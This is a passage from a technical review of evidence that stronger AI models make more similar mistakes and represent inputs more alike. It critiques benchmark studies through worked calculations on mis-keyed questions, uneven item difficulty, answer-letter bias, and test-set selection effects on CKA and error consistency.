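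They also measured agreement on questions where at least one model is wrong. On Hugging Face, pairs of strong models agreed no more often on these questions than pairs of weak models. That isn't strong evidence against the trend, because this measure tends to fall as accuracy rises. If errors are independent, both models are wrong on a third of these questions when each is 50% accurate, but on only about 5% when each is 90% accurate.

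The regressions can't control for every family connection. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Models from different companies may share training data, or one may have learned from another's answers. If stronger models have more such hidden connections, accuracy will appear to explain similarity that comes from shared origins. The standard errors are also likely to be too small, because each Hugging Face model appears in 348 pairs.

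Goel and colleagues studied 130 models from the same Hugging Face leaderboard, so their results aren't an independent replication. They tested the models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on 23 tasks from Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and computed each model's average CAPA with the other developers' models in its group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and the trend appeared in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and most of the Big-Bench Hard tasks.

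The trend also appeared with error consistency and with CAPA computed from top answers, so confidence alone doesn't explain it. But the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' answer probabilities showed no clear trend and varied widely. This is surprising because shared correct answers should make the probabilities more alike as accuracy rises, even without any correction. One possible reason is that confident models differ more sharply when they disagree.

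Part of the rise in similarity may come from the weakest models. They include a version of Pythia with only 160 million parameters, which may do little better than guess on difficult questions. Independent guesses would give a CAPA near 0, so similarity could rise simply because stronger models stop guessing and begin to make systematic errors. If capable models are converging, the trend should continue within the upper groups.

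Goel and colleagues made three further checks:

- Question difficulty: average CAPA was almost the same for easy and hard questions, with a slight increase for the hardest. They conclude that difficulty isn't a major confounder, but they averaged over all accuracy groups and so didn't test whether the trend persists among equally hard questions.
- Instruction tuning: the trend was steeper among models fine-tuned to follow instructions than among base models. The tuned models may have learned from similar instruction data.
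- Architecture: they compared a version of Falcon3 that uses Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, with a transformer version of Falcon3 and with transformers from other developers. The other developers' models were within 5 percentage points of the Mamba model's accuracy.

The architecture check gave these CAPA values:

| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
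| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

In every comparison, the Falcon transformer is more than twice as similar to Llama and Mistral as Falcon Mamba is. A shared architecture may therefore raise CAPA considerably, although Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. With only one Mamba model of each type, we can't separate the effect of architecture from other differences in how the two Falcon versions were made.

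### How wrong answer keys can create the trend

A *mis-keyed* question has a wrong official answer. Models that give the true answer are all marked wrong, so their agreement counts as a shared mistake, even though the control was supposed to exclude agreement on correct answers.

Suppose that 6% of the questions are mis-keyed and all models give the same answer to them. On the remaining questions, models err independently and choose at random among three wrong options, so they share mistakes only by chance. If two weak models are both genuinely wrong on 36% of all questions, they are both marked wrong on 42%. They give the same answer on the 6% that are mis-keyed and on a third of the 36%, which makes 18%. Their measured agreement on questions where both are marked wrong is therefore 18/42, or 0.43.

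If two strong models are both genuinely wrong on only 4% of the questions, they agree on 6% plus a third of 4%, out of 10%. Their agreement is 0.73. The strong models make genuine errors less often, so the mis-keyed questions form 60% of their joint errors, compared with 14% for the weak pair. The other measures rise too:

| | Weak pair | Strong pair | Either pair without mis-keyed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
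| Measured accuracy of each model | 36% | 75% | – |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Error consistency | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0 |
| CAPA, computed from top answers | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0 |

Neither kappa nor CAPA protects against the problem, because both correct for how many errors the models make, not for whether the errors are genuine. Assuming that weak models also give the true answer to mis-keyed questions understates the trend. Weak models often wouldn't know the true answer, so their answers would scatter and their agreement would start closer to one third.

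Wrong answer keys could conceivably account for all the agreement that Kim and colleagues found on Helm, but this is less plausible on Hugging Face. If models otherwise chose wrong options at random, mis-keyed questions would have to make up about 40% of joint errors on Helm and 34% on Hugging Face to produce the mean agreement. Kim and colleagues' regressions imply that a typical pair of models is wrong together on roughly 16% of Helm's questions and 41% of Hugging Face's. About 6% of all questions would therefore have to be mis-keyed on Helm and 14% on Hugging Face, which would be a very high error rate for a benchmark. A smaller number of wrong keys could still make agreement rise with accuracy, even if the rest of the similarity has other causes.

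Goel and colleagues' finding that the trend holds in every MMLU-Pro subject doesn't rule out mis-keyed questions as the explanation either, unless some subjects have none. Experts could test this more directly by checking the questions where strong models agree on an answer that differs from the official one, removing those with wrong keys, and computing the trend again. Removing all the questions where this happens would also remove genuine shared errors.

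Benchmark questions can be flawed even after careful review. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal specialists had reviewed. Of the ten questions that models missed most often, one had an option that gave two different percentages for the same figure, one was ambiguous, and two referred to a document that the models hadn't received. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed only about 29 questions, so even a few flawed questions could account for a noticeable share of its errors.

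Kim and colleagues' third dataset has a similar weakness, although it contains no multiple-choice questions. Twenty language models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers subtracted human ratings from the models' ratings to get each model's errors. These errors correlated more strongly between models that agreed better with the human ratings. But any noise in a human rating enters every model's error on that résumé. If the human noise has a variance of 1 and each model adds independent noise with a variance of 3, two models' errors correlate at 0.25. If the models become more accurate and their own variance falls to 0.5, the correlation rises to 0.67, even though they still share no mistakes.

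### Attractive wrong options

Even when the answer key is correct, models choose some wrong options more often than others. If one of three wrong options draws 70% of wrong answers and the other two draw 15% each, two models that err independently will agree on 0.7² + 2 × 0.15², or 53.5%, of the questions they both get wrong. Compared with a baseline of one third, this would look like a strong connection between the models.

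Better models may also share more mistakes because some wrong options are more attractive than others. A weak model that knows nothing about a question chooses among all three wrong options when it errs. A better model may rule out one of them but still miss the right answer. If two such models rule out the same option, their wrong answers match half the time, and if both rule out the same two, their wrong answers always match. This agreement again comes from shared correct knowledge, here about which options are wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to being correct, and that existing measures, including CAPA, ignore this.

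A better baseline would use the popularity of each wrong option. If option $i$ receives a share $q_i$ of the wrong answers, two independent errors match with probability $q_1^2+q_2^2+\dots$. The shares should ideally come from people who took the same test. If they come from the models themselves, the baseline will include any convergence common to all the models and so hide it. The shares should also be estimated separately for strong and weak test-takers, since their wrong answers may differ.

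Manrique and colleagues' study suggests that newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, still share many mistakes. On average, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60%. If it measures the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model fails scores 100%, and a question that two models fail scores 67% on average even if they choose at random among three wrong options.

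The failure of majority voting is clearer evidence of correlated errors. If the 15 models had erred independently at their actual accuracies, a majority vote would have been right on about 98% of the questions. It was right on 84.3%, below Gemini's 90.5%. Some questions are harder than others for all models, which could explain much of the shortfall from 98% even if no particular models are especially similar.

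Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option, and found that the strongest models formed a tight cluster regardless of developer. They interpret this as a shared level of competence. The cluster doesn't show that strong models share more mistakes, because matching correct answers also count as agreement. If errors were independent, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 would agree on 79% of the questions, and the two weakest models on 40%.

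### Favourite answer letters

A model that can't answer a question may favour a particular letter. Two models that favour the same letter will then make the same mistakes for a reason unrelated to the questions' content. For example, suppose the correct answers are evenly distributed over four letters and both models always guess, choosing "A" 90% of the time and "B", "C" and "D" equally often otherwise. They then give the same answer on 87% of the questions they both get wrong. If one favours "A" and the other "D" to the same degree, they do so on only 9%.

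Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested how much such preferences matter. He gave 500 MMLU questions to 24 models four times, moving the options to different letters each time. Errors caused by a gap in knowledge should recur on the same question wherever the options move, while errors caused by a letter preference should depend on which letter holds the correct answer. He then looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what a single overall level of skill would predict.

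The largest such pattern followed the answer letters. When a question's correct answer moved to a new letter, the question's place in the pattern correlated at 0.60 to 0.64 with the places of questions whose correct answer previously had that letter, and at no more than 0.16 with its own previous place. The pattern depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" in 81% of its replies to the original questions. Without Llama-3.2-1B, the pattern was no stronger than a fitted statistical model of skill and guessing could produce, though some weaker letter-related structure remained.

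Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly in all four positions. This left a marginal excess linked to Llama-3.2-1B and to two pairs of near-duplicates, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The excess disappeared when he kept only one model from each group of closely related models. The test could easily miss weaker structure. It also measured which questions models get wrong together, not whether they choose the same wrong option, so it doesn't directly test Kim and colleagues' result.

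Letter preferences seem less likely than wrong answer keys to explain the capability trend. They matter most when a model guesses, and weak models guess more. If weak models prefer the same letter, they agree more often, which makes the trend look smaller. If they prefer different letters, they agree less often, and similarity appears to rise as better models stop guessing. Averaging over several orderings of the answer options would remove most of this effect from pairwise comparisons too.

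### What shared mistakes reveal about representations

Kim et al. and Goel et al. measured models' answers, not their internal activations. Kim et al. suggest that similar representations may explain the shared errors, but they didn't test this. Shared errors are easier to explain by a common cause, such as similar training text or fine-tuning data, or the wording of the question. Any of these could produce shared errors even if the two networks' similarity matrices differed.

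Geirhos and colleagues describe shared errors as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a shared strategy. Their example is two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which always return the same list but use different steps. Neural networks can also give the same answers, including wrong ones, with very different hidden activations, as in Braun and colleagues' elephant example.

Two networks with very similar representations can make different mistakes. Many errors occur on inputs near the boundary between two answers, where a small difference in the final layer can change the answer. Low error consistency would therefore be weak evidence against similar representations, especially if the models make few errors.

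Geirhos and colleagues' results suggest that errors and internal structure can be only loosely connected. They compared 16 standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet on several kinds of altered images. The networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's errors were. The highest kappa, 0.79, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have different designs and very different depths. Yet other researchers had found substantial internal differences even between copies of one network trained from different random seeds. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how such different networks make such similar errors.

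Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also didn't generally make errors more like people's. Their errors were no more consistent with people's on line drawings or on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They were more consistent on silhouettes and less consistent on ordinary photographs. If better networks shared mistakes because they were all approaching an accurate model of the world, it's not obvious why people's mistakes would be so different. The networks' shared training set is a simpler explanation for the mistakes they have in common.

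However, shared mistakes contain information that accuracy leaves out. When two models choose the same wrong option, they agree about more than which answer is correct, and CAPA also compares the probabilities they give to all the options. For language models, those probabilities partly reflect the geometry of the last layer. To find out how much, a researcher could compute CKA or the neighbour score for pairs of openly available models after removing labels, then test whether, at the same accuracy, pairs that share more mistakes are also more alike internally. The questions would need verified answer keys, and the comparison would need to include earlier layers, which the answers constrain much less.

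## What changes when models are compared on hard examples?

Models can make the same mistakes just because some items are harder. Most image classifiers may misclassify a blurred photograph, even if they have little in common internally. Correcting for accuracy doesn't remove this effect, so researchers have tried dropping the easiest and hardest items, or comparing models' representations separately on easy and hard ones. But dropping items can make models look less alike than they are, and the evidence on representations is still weak.

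### Why uneven difficulty creates shared mistakes

The mathematics comes from software engineering. One way to make a safety-critical program more reliable is to have several people write it separately, run all the versions and take a majority vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that writing the versions separately isn't enough to make their failures independent, although engineers often assumed it was.

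Let $q(x)$ be the share of all programmers, or of all the models that someone might train, whose version fails on input $x$. Now pick two versions at random. On a given input, both fail with probability $q(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[q(x)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}[q(x)]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}\big[q(x)\big].$$

The first term on the right is the rate we would expect if failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative. Two versions therefore fail together more often than this rate, unless every input is equally difficult.

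The same variance determines error consistency, the agreement between two models' right-or-wrong records after correcting for accuracy. If models fail on an average share $m$ of the items, two randomly chosen models have an error consistency of about $\operatorname{Var}[q(x)]/(m(1-m))$. In every row of this table, the models fail on 30% of the items:

| How difficult the items are | Both models fail | Error consistency |
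|---|---|---|
| Every item defeats 30% of models | 9% | 0 |
| Half the items defeat 10% of models, the other half 50% | 13% | 0.19 |
| Three quarters of the items defeat 10% of models, the rest 90% | 21% | 0.57 |
| 70% of the items defeat no model, the rest defeat all | 30% | 1 |

Uneven difficulty, like wrong answer keys, can make error consistency rise with capability, because items that every model gets wrong make up a larger share of strong models' errors. Error consistency can also fall as models improve. If the models in the third row of the table learned to solve the hard quarter of the items as often as the rest, their error consistency would fall from 0.57 to 0.

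Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system, and were told not to discuss the work. Knight and Leveson ran each program on one million random inputs, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of them. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than independence predicted, and on some inputs eight failed together. When asked which parts of the task were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

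AI systems that write programs show the same effect. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports 429 coincident failures in one million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent.

Shared failures also limit the benefit of voting. Suppose 10% of inputs are hard, with 80% of programs failing on each, and no program fails on the rest. A single program then fails on 8% of inputs on average, but a majority vote among three fails on about 9%, because the majority is usually wrong on the hard inputs.

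The variance formula doesn't depend on why an input is hard. An ambiguous specification and a mistake in a popular textbook would both raise $q(x)$. Similarly, most networks may misclassify a photograph because it is too dark, or because they all rely on the background to recognise objects. That shared reliance is a similarity between the networks. Controlling for difficulty removes the effects of both causes, so it can remove some of the convergence researchers are looking for.

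*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's analysis to programs that improve through debugging. It examines whether testing makes the versions less diverse as it makes each one more reliable. Something similar could happen to neural networks if training removes the errors that only some networks make and leaves the ones that most of them make. The better networks would then share a larger proportion of their remaining errors.

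### Trivial and impossible images

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, showed how strongly uneven difficulty affects comparisons of image classifiers. They trained variants of ResNet-18 on ImageNet, usually changing one thing at a time, such as the random seed, image order, learning rate or training data. They also trained a network with a different design. The 13 networks they compared had similar accuracies, between 66% and 71%.

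The networks' error consistency with the original ResNet-18 was about 0.7, whatever Meding and colleagues changed. Changing the architecture made no more difference than the small random variations in a graphics processor's arithmetic. All 13 networks were right on 48.2% of the 50,000 test images and all were wrong on 14.3%. If every image had been equally difficult and the networks had erred independently, all 13 would have been right on about 0.8% of the images and all wrong on almost none.

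A second comparison covered 11 very different models, including a vision transformer, a model trained without labels, a heavily compressed network and the image-text model CLIP. Meding and colleagues called an image "trivial" if at least ten of the models got it right, and "impossible" if at least ten got it wrong. 46.0% of the images were trivial and 11.5% were impossible. Only the remaining 42.5% were of much use for studying how the models differ.

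Wrong labels explain only part of this pattern. About 6% of ImageNet's test images have label errors, so even if all of those images were impossible, they would make up only about half of the impossible group. People can also recognize much of the difficulty. Nine observers looked at pairs of images, one that all the networks had classified correctly and one that all had missed, and picked the missed image as the harder one 81% of the time. Networks tended to fail on images with several kinds of object or an unusual presentation. The networks' average accuracy was 64% on images with a clear main category and 37% on images without one.

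Networks can share errors even when the images contain no objects. Meding and colleagues generated images of pure noise in 100 classes that differed only in the strength of the noise. Neighbouring classes are easy to tell apart when the noise is weak, but nearly indistinguishable when it is strong. Networks trained on these images also made highly consistent errors. We know a cause of these shared errors because Meding and colleagues built the uneven difficulty into the data.

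### What happens when the unanimous images are dropped

Meding and colleagues then removed the trivial and impossible images from the test set and measured error consistency again, without retraining the networks. It was now close to zero for many pairs of networks. They conclude that some of the networks had learned independent ways of separating the classes, and that the trivial and impossible images had hidden these differences.

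They considered the objection that removing images might itself cause the fall. They replied that error consistency compares two models at a time, and two models could still agree or disagree on the remaining images.

However, a small example shows that removal can lower the score by itself. Suppose three models are each right on a random half of the images, independently of one another. There are eight equally likely combinations of right and wrong answers. Removing the two unanimous ones leaves six, and in each of these, two models agree and the third differs. Any given pair therefore agrees on two of the six combinations, or one third of the images. Each model is still right half the time, so the agreement expected by chance is one half, and

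$$\kappa=\frac{\tfrac13-\tfrac12}{1-\tfrac12}=-\frac13.$$

Although the models are independent, after the removal they appear to make mistakes on the same examples less often than chance predicts. This particular bias shrinks quickly as the number of models grows. For $n$ independent models with 50% accuracy, kappa after removal is $-1/(2^{n-1}-1)$, which is practically zero for 13 models because they are almost never unanimous by chance.

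Meding and colleagues' 13 networks were unanimous on 62.5% of the images, though, so removal has a much larger effect on them. Every unanimous image counts as an agreement for every pair. Removing these images therefore takes away many agreements and no disagreements. Take two networks that both have the average accuracy of 69%, and let $\kappa$ be their error consistency on all the images. They are then both wrong on a share $0.096+0.214\kappa$ of the images. Removal subtracts 0.143 from this share and leaves 37.5% of the images. The new error consistency is

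$$\kappa_{\text{after}}\approx 2.31\,(\kappa-0.567).$$

A pair that scores 0.70 before removal must score about 0.31 afterward, and a pair that scores 0.567 must score 0, whatever the networks are like inside. Removal keeps the pairs in the same order but makes the existing differences between them 2.3 times as large. This can be useful, but a score near zero doesn't show that two networks make independent decisions on images in general.

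The formula is exact only for pairs with average accuracy, and only when the removed images are those on which all models agree. In the comparison of 11 models, Meding and colleagues also removed images on which one model disagreed with the rest, so they removed some disagreements too.

### Letting other models define difficulty

Researchers can avoid the bias from chance agreement by using separate models to decide which images are hard. In the example with three independent models, suppose three other models choose which images to drop. Their choice doesn't depend on the luck of the compared models, so error consistency stays at 0, the correct value.

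A more realistic calculation assumes that networks err independently on any given image and that the images' difficulties follow a beta distribution, a standard family of curves between 0 and 1. The curve that gives an average accuracy of 69% and an error consistency of 0.70 predicts that 13 networks will all be right on 48.5% of images and all wrong on 13.7%, close to the 48.2% and 14.3% that Meding and colleagues observed. This curve is U-shaped, with most images either very easy or very hard, and their own simulations also suggested such a shape.

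Dropping the images on which a group of networks is unanimous then has these effects:

| Number of networks in the group | Error consistency on all images | After dropping images by the compared networks' own answers | After dropping images by the answers of an equally large separate group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | −0.33 | 0.29 |
| 13 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

When a separate group of 13 networks selects the test images, error consistency still falls from 0.70 to 0.39. This part of the fall is legitimate because the remaining images vary less in difficulty and so produce fewer shared errors. The further drop to 0.31 comes from letting the compared networks select the images they are tested on. When only three networks are compared, the same mistake turns a clearly positive score into a negative one.

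The networks in this calculation are interchangeable, so no pair has anything special in common. Yet their error consistency after removal can be −0.33 or 0.39, depending on how a researcher chooses the images. To decide whether two real networks are unusually similar, a researcher should compare their error consistency with the value that such a calculation predicts for the same selection of images, rather than with zero.

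Testing a separate group of networks still doesn't show why an image is hard. If all ImageNet networks rely on texture, for instance, a separate group trained on ImageNet will too. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) instead measured difficulty using existing data on how well people recognise distorted photographs. They compared human accuracy under each of 65 combinations of distortion type and strength with accuracy on undistorted photographs, then sorted the combinations into four levels of difficulty.

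Which models made the most human-like errors depended on how difficult the images were. Convolutional networks were more human-like than vision transformers when the distortions were moderately difficult for people, but less so when they were very difficult. At the highest level of difficulty, people did no better than guessing, and their errors had little in common even with each other's. Eckhardt and Lee's formula explains this, because when everyone guesses, each observer is equally likely to get every image wrong, so the variance of difficulty is zero. The most useful test items are therefore hard ones that some models can still solve.

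Human accuracy isn't a complete solution either. Xu and colleagues measured difficulty for whole sets of images with the same distortion, but images within a set can vary in difficulty, and an image that is hard for people may be easy for networks. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) adjusted the strength of six artificial distortions so that, at the highest level, either people or one particular vision transformer could only guess. This fixes the difficulty in advance, but a level that is very hard for one reference model may not be equally hard for others.

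### Comparing representations on easy and hard questions

Dropping images changes the measured overlap in errors, but we also want to know whether models represent hard items differently. Meding and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to compare their networks' last layers across the whole test set, not just the hard items, and again found that all the training changes had much the same effect.

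Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, separated their test questions by difficulty. They studied 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models answered 800 questions, 200 from each of four benchmarks: GSM8K (mathematics word problems), ARC-Challenge (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text). For each question, Usama and Chang recorded every model's activations at the last token of the input, before the model began to answer.

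Most of the analysis used 14 of the models, which gives 91 pairs. Usama and Chang called a question hard if at most four of the 14 got it right, and easy if at least ten did. They then computed the CKA of every pair on each set:

| Questions | Mean CKA |
|---|---|
| Hard: 0 to 4 models right (201 questions) | 0.897 |
| Easy: 10 to 14 models right (224 questions) | 0.830 |
| Both models in the pair wrong | 0.959 |
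| One right and one wrong | 0.935 |
| Both right | 0.897 |

The models were more alike on questions that most of them failed. The neighbour score was also higher on hard questions (0.645) than on easy ones (0.584). Adding two much larger models, with 70 billion and 72 billion parameters, hardly changed the CKA gap. The pattern was stronger in four models without instruction tuning, whose CKA was 0.962 on questions none of them solved and 0.827 on questions all of them solved.

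If shared correct answers were the main reason for these models' similarity, CKA should be highest where both models are right, but Usama and Chang found the opposite. They also found higher CKA on questions the two models answered differently (0.951) than on questions where they gave the same answer (0.906).

This evidence applies to only some layers, however. Usama and Chang averaged the scores for right and wrong answers over the middle layers, but the answers should have the most influence near the output. The questions also have no common set of labels like the classes of an image dataset. Two models that correctly answer a science question and a question about a misconception need not place the two questions close together. The mechanism that raises CKA between accurate image classifiers may therefore be weak here in any case.

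Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA on GSM8K of 0.76 for hard questions and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic problems have few correct methods, so models that solve them must work in similar ways, while other questions allow many lines of reasoning. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result. Of the four benchmarks, two clearly showed the reported pattern, GSM8K clearly reversed it, and HellaSwag showed a difference of only 0.007 between hard and easy questions.

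### Reasons to doubt the difficulty result

The main comparison pools all four benchmarks, which can distort CKA. A mathematics problem looks different from a HellaSwag passage, so models may separate the benchmarks whether or not they can solve the questions. Suppose two models share only one direction, which separates two benchmarks, and the rest of each model's variance is spread evenly over 500 private dimensions. If half the questions come from each benchmark and the shared direction accounts for 9% of the variance, CKA is 0.83. If nine tenths of the questions come from one benchmark, CKA for the same two models is 0.39. The hard and easy sets could therefore differ in CKA if they mix the benchmarks in different proportions.

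Pooling can't explain the gaps within ARC-Challenge (0.110) and TruthfulQA (0.084), since each covers a single benchmark. But the questions within a benchmark can also differ in length, topic and wording. Hard questions may vary more in these ways, and any language model would encode that variation.

The number of questions matters too, because ordinary CKA is higher in small samples. The hard and easy sets are nearly the same size, so sample size can't explain the main gap. It could easily explain the high CKA of 0.912 on the five questions that all 14 models solved. It also makes the scores for individual pairs hard to compare. The two most accurate models are each right about 71% of the time, so if their errors were independent, they would both be right on about 400 questions and both wrong on only about 70. The small sample would raise their CKA on the questions they both got wrong. Two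 weak models would have few questions that they both got right, which would raise their CKA on those instead, so the effects may roughly cancel in the average over all pairs.

A more serious problem is that untrained models score higher on similarity than trained ones. Usama and Chang found an average CKA of 0.864 for models with random weights, compared with 0.612 for trained models. The neighbour scores were 0.592 and 0.435, respectively. Models can evidently reach a high CKA on these questions without having learned anything, presumably because they process the same text with similar architectures. Cui and colleagues addressed this problem for images by subtracting the similarity of the raw inputs, and the same correction would help here. If hard questions have more distinctive texts, part of the gap between hard and easy questions could appear even in untrained models.

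Usama and Chang conclude that training pushes models apart from a similar starting point. Even if that is true, better-trained models could still be more alike than worse-trained ones. Similarity might fall early in training, as models lose what they shared through their architecture, and rise again as they learn the same structure from their data. Comparing random models with fully trained ones can't show whether similarity fell and then rose in between.

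It is also unclear how some of the numbers fit together. The overall CKA of 0.612 between trained models is well below the values for both the hard and the easy questions, so these averages probably cover different layers. Usama and Chang report that CKA drops from 0.875 to 0.274 after the layer where a simple classifier can first predict whether the model will be right, which is difficult to reconcile with the CKA of 0.917 they give for the deep layers.

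The difficulty levels themselves may be unreliable, because some of the accuracies are odd:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on the 800 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 1.5 billion | 55.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 3 billion | 56.4% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 7 billion | 49.4% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 14 billion | 51.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 72 billion | 80.1% |

We would expect the model with 14 billion parameters to do much better than the one with 1.5 billion, since both belong to the same family. The 3-billion model also scored higher without instruction tuning (62.9%) than with it. Answer formatting might explain these scores, because the scoring program counts a right answer as wrong if it doesn't recognise the format. Usama and Chang mention that answers are difficult to extract from models without instruction tuning, and tuned models could be affected as well. Models would then have solved some of the "hard" questions,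 and some pairs in the "both wrong" group would both be right.

The 14 models that Usama and Chang compared also determined which questions counted as hard. This is less of a problem than in Meding and colleagues' experiment because CKA isn't computed from right and wrong answers, so removing unanimous questions doesn't necessarily lower it. But each pair of models still influences which questions it is tested on. Using a separate group of models to select the questions would avoid this.

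Even if the result were reliable, it would not directly contradict the capability trend. Usama and Chang compare the same models on different questions, while the trend concerns different models on the same questions. Models could be more alike on hard questions at every level of capability and still become more alike as they improve. A direct test would take hard questions from a single benchmark and check whether pairs of strong models are more alike on them than pairs of weak models.

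Usama and Chang also tested whether information about correctness carries over between models. They trained a linear classifier to predict from one model's activations whether that model would be right, then applied it to another model's activations to predict whether that second model would be right. It succeeded 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always predicting the more common outcome. Differences in question difficulty may be enough to explain this small gain. If the same questions are hard for both models, a classifier that detects hard questions will predict the errors of both, even if they reason differently.

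### Images on which models disagree

Difficulty depends on right and wrong answers, but researchers can also sort images by how differently models represent them. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) did this with the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions that Huh and colleagues used. The method needs no labels, so it avoids errors in answer keys and formatting problems.

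They used four large vision transformers with different training. One had learned to fill in missing parts of images, one to recognise altered views of the same image, and one to match images with captions; the fourth was a version of the third with further training on ImageNet labels. The method, *generalized Procrustes analysis*, has three main steps:

1. Centre each model's representations and scale them to the same overall size.
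2. Rotate each model's representations so that all four come as close as possible to a shared average.
3. For each image, measure the distance between each model's rotated representation and the shared average.

The mean of these four distances is the image's *dispersion*. A low value means the vision models represent the image similarly relative to the other images. Rotation doesn't change the distances between images, so the alignment preserves any differences in how the models arrange them.

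Hosseini and colleagues then compared each vision model with language models given the captions, using a version of CKA restricted to near neighbours. Alignment between vision and language was highest on the low-dispersion images, in some cases about twice as high as on the high-dispersion or randomly chosen ones. The image selection didn't use the language models, so it didn't guarantee this result.

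In a second check, removing the quarter of the pictures with the highest dispersion raised alignment for every combination of the four vision models and 12 language models, while removing the quarter with the lowest dispersion reduced it. Each removal left 768 pictures, so sample size can't explain the difference.

Hosseini and colleagues also tested whether dispersion depends on the choice of vision models. They computed it from three of the models and compared it with how far the fourth deviated from their shared average. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.43. Some images thus tend to produce disagreement among vision models in general, but dispersion among three models accounts for at most 18% of the variation in the fourth model's deviations. The correlation was highest for the model trained on captions, which had a close relative among the other three.

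Low dispersion could mean more than one thing. Vision models may represent an image of a single familiar object similarly, and its caption may also describe it well. Dispersion would then measure how clearly the image shows something people can put into words, much as the number of objects affected difficulty in Meding and colleagues' study. Dispersion also depends on the length of the representation. The same disagreement in direction produces twice the distance when the representation is twice as long. Some low-dispersion images may therefore just lie close to the average of all the images.

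These results show that the choice of images can change the measured alignment by as much as a factor of two, even with the same models. They don't show whether better models are more alike on a fixed set of images. To test that, a researcher could use other vision models to sort the images into low-dispersion and high-dispersion groups, then plot alignment against capability for each group. If alignment rose with capability only on the low-dispersion images, better models would be converging mainly on content that vision models already represent in similar ways.

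## Do models that share no task converge as they improve?

A language model predicts text and a vision model processes images, so getting the same answers right can't directly make them alike. In Huh and colleagues' experiment, more skilled language models were nevertheless more similar to vision models. Later studies found this pattern under some conditions but not others.

The two models process the same subject matter, because each caption describes its picture. If better language models merely sort captions more reliably into broad topics, they will look more like a vision model that sorts the pictures into the same topics. None of the later studies rules this out.

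### How a topic can act like a label

Suppose 1,024 captioned pictures fall into sixteen topics, such as castles, insects and football teams, with 64 pictures in each. A vision model finds all ten of a picture's nearest neighbours within its topic, but in random order. A language model draws a share $r$ of each caption's neighbours from the right topic, also at random. Each of these has a 10/63 chance of being on the vision model's list, so the expected neighbour score is

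$$r\times\frac{10}{63}.$$

The score rises from 0.05 for a weak language model with $r=0.3$ to 0.10 for $r=0.6$ and 0.14 for a strong one with $r=0.9$. This rise would look like the capability trend, even though the two models never agree within a topic. It also covers most of the range that Huh and colleagues observed, where the maximum was 0.16.

The controls from the earlier sections don't help when two models share no task, because the models have no common accuracy to match and no common outputs to remove. A researcher would have to control for the topics instead, but nobody has listed them.

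The comparison also works best with vision models that learned from images alone, such as DINOv2, because CLIP learned from captions and supervised models learned from labels that are themselves words.

### What shuffled pairings rule out

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) considered whether model size could be a simpler explanation for the trend. Better language models are usually wider and deeper, and both width and depth can raise a similarity score.

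The small-sample effect described earlier raises CKA more in wider layers. On 1,024 inputs, two unrelated representations with variance spread evenly across dimensions have an expected CKA of about 0.43 if each has 768 dimensions and 0.80 if each has 4,096. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, so their scores are more likely to be high when researchers keep only the best-matching pair.

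Gröger and colleagues correct for both at once:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers, and keep the highest score, $s$.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, using the same shuffle for all layers, and find the highest score again. Repeat this a few hundred times.
3. Find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Report $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or 0 if $s$ is below $\tau$.

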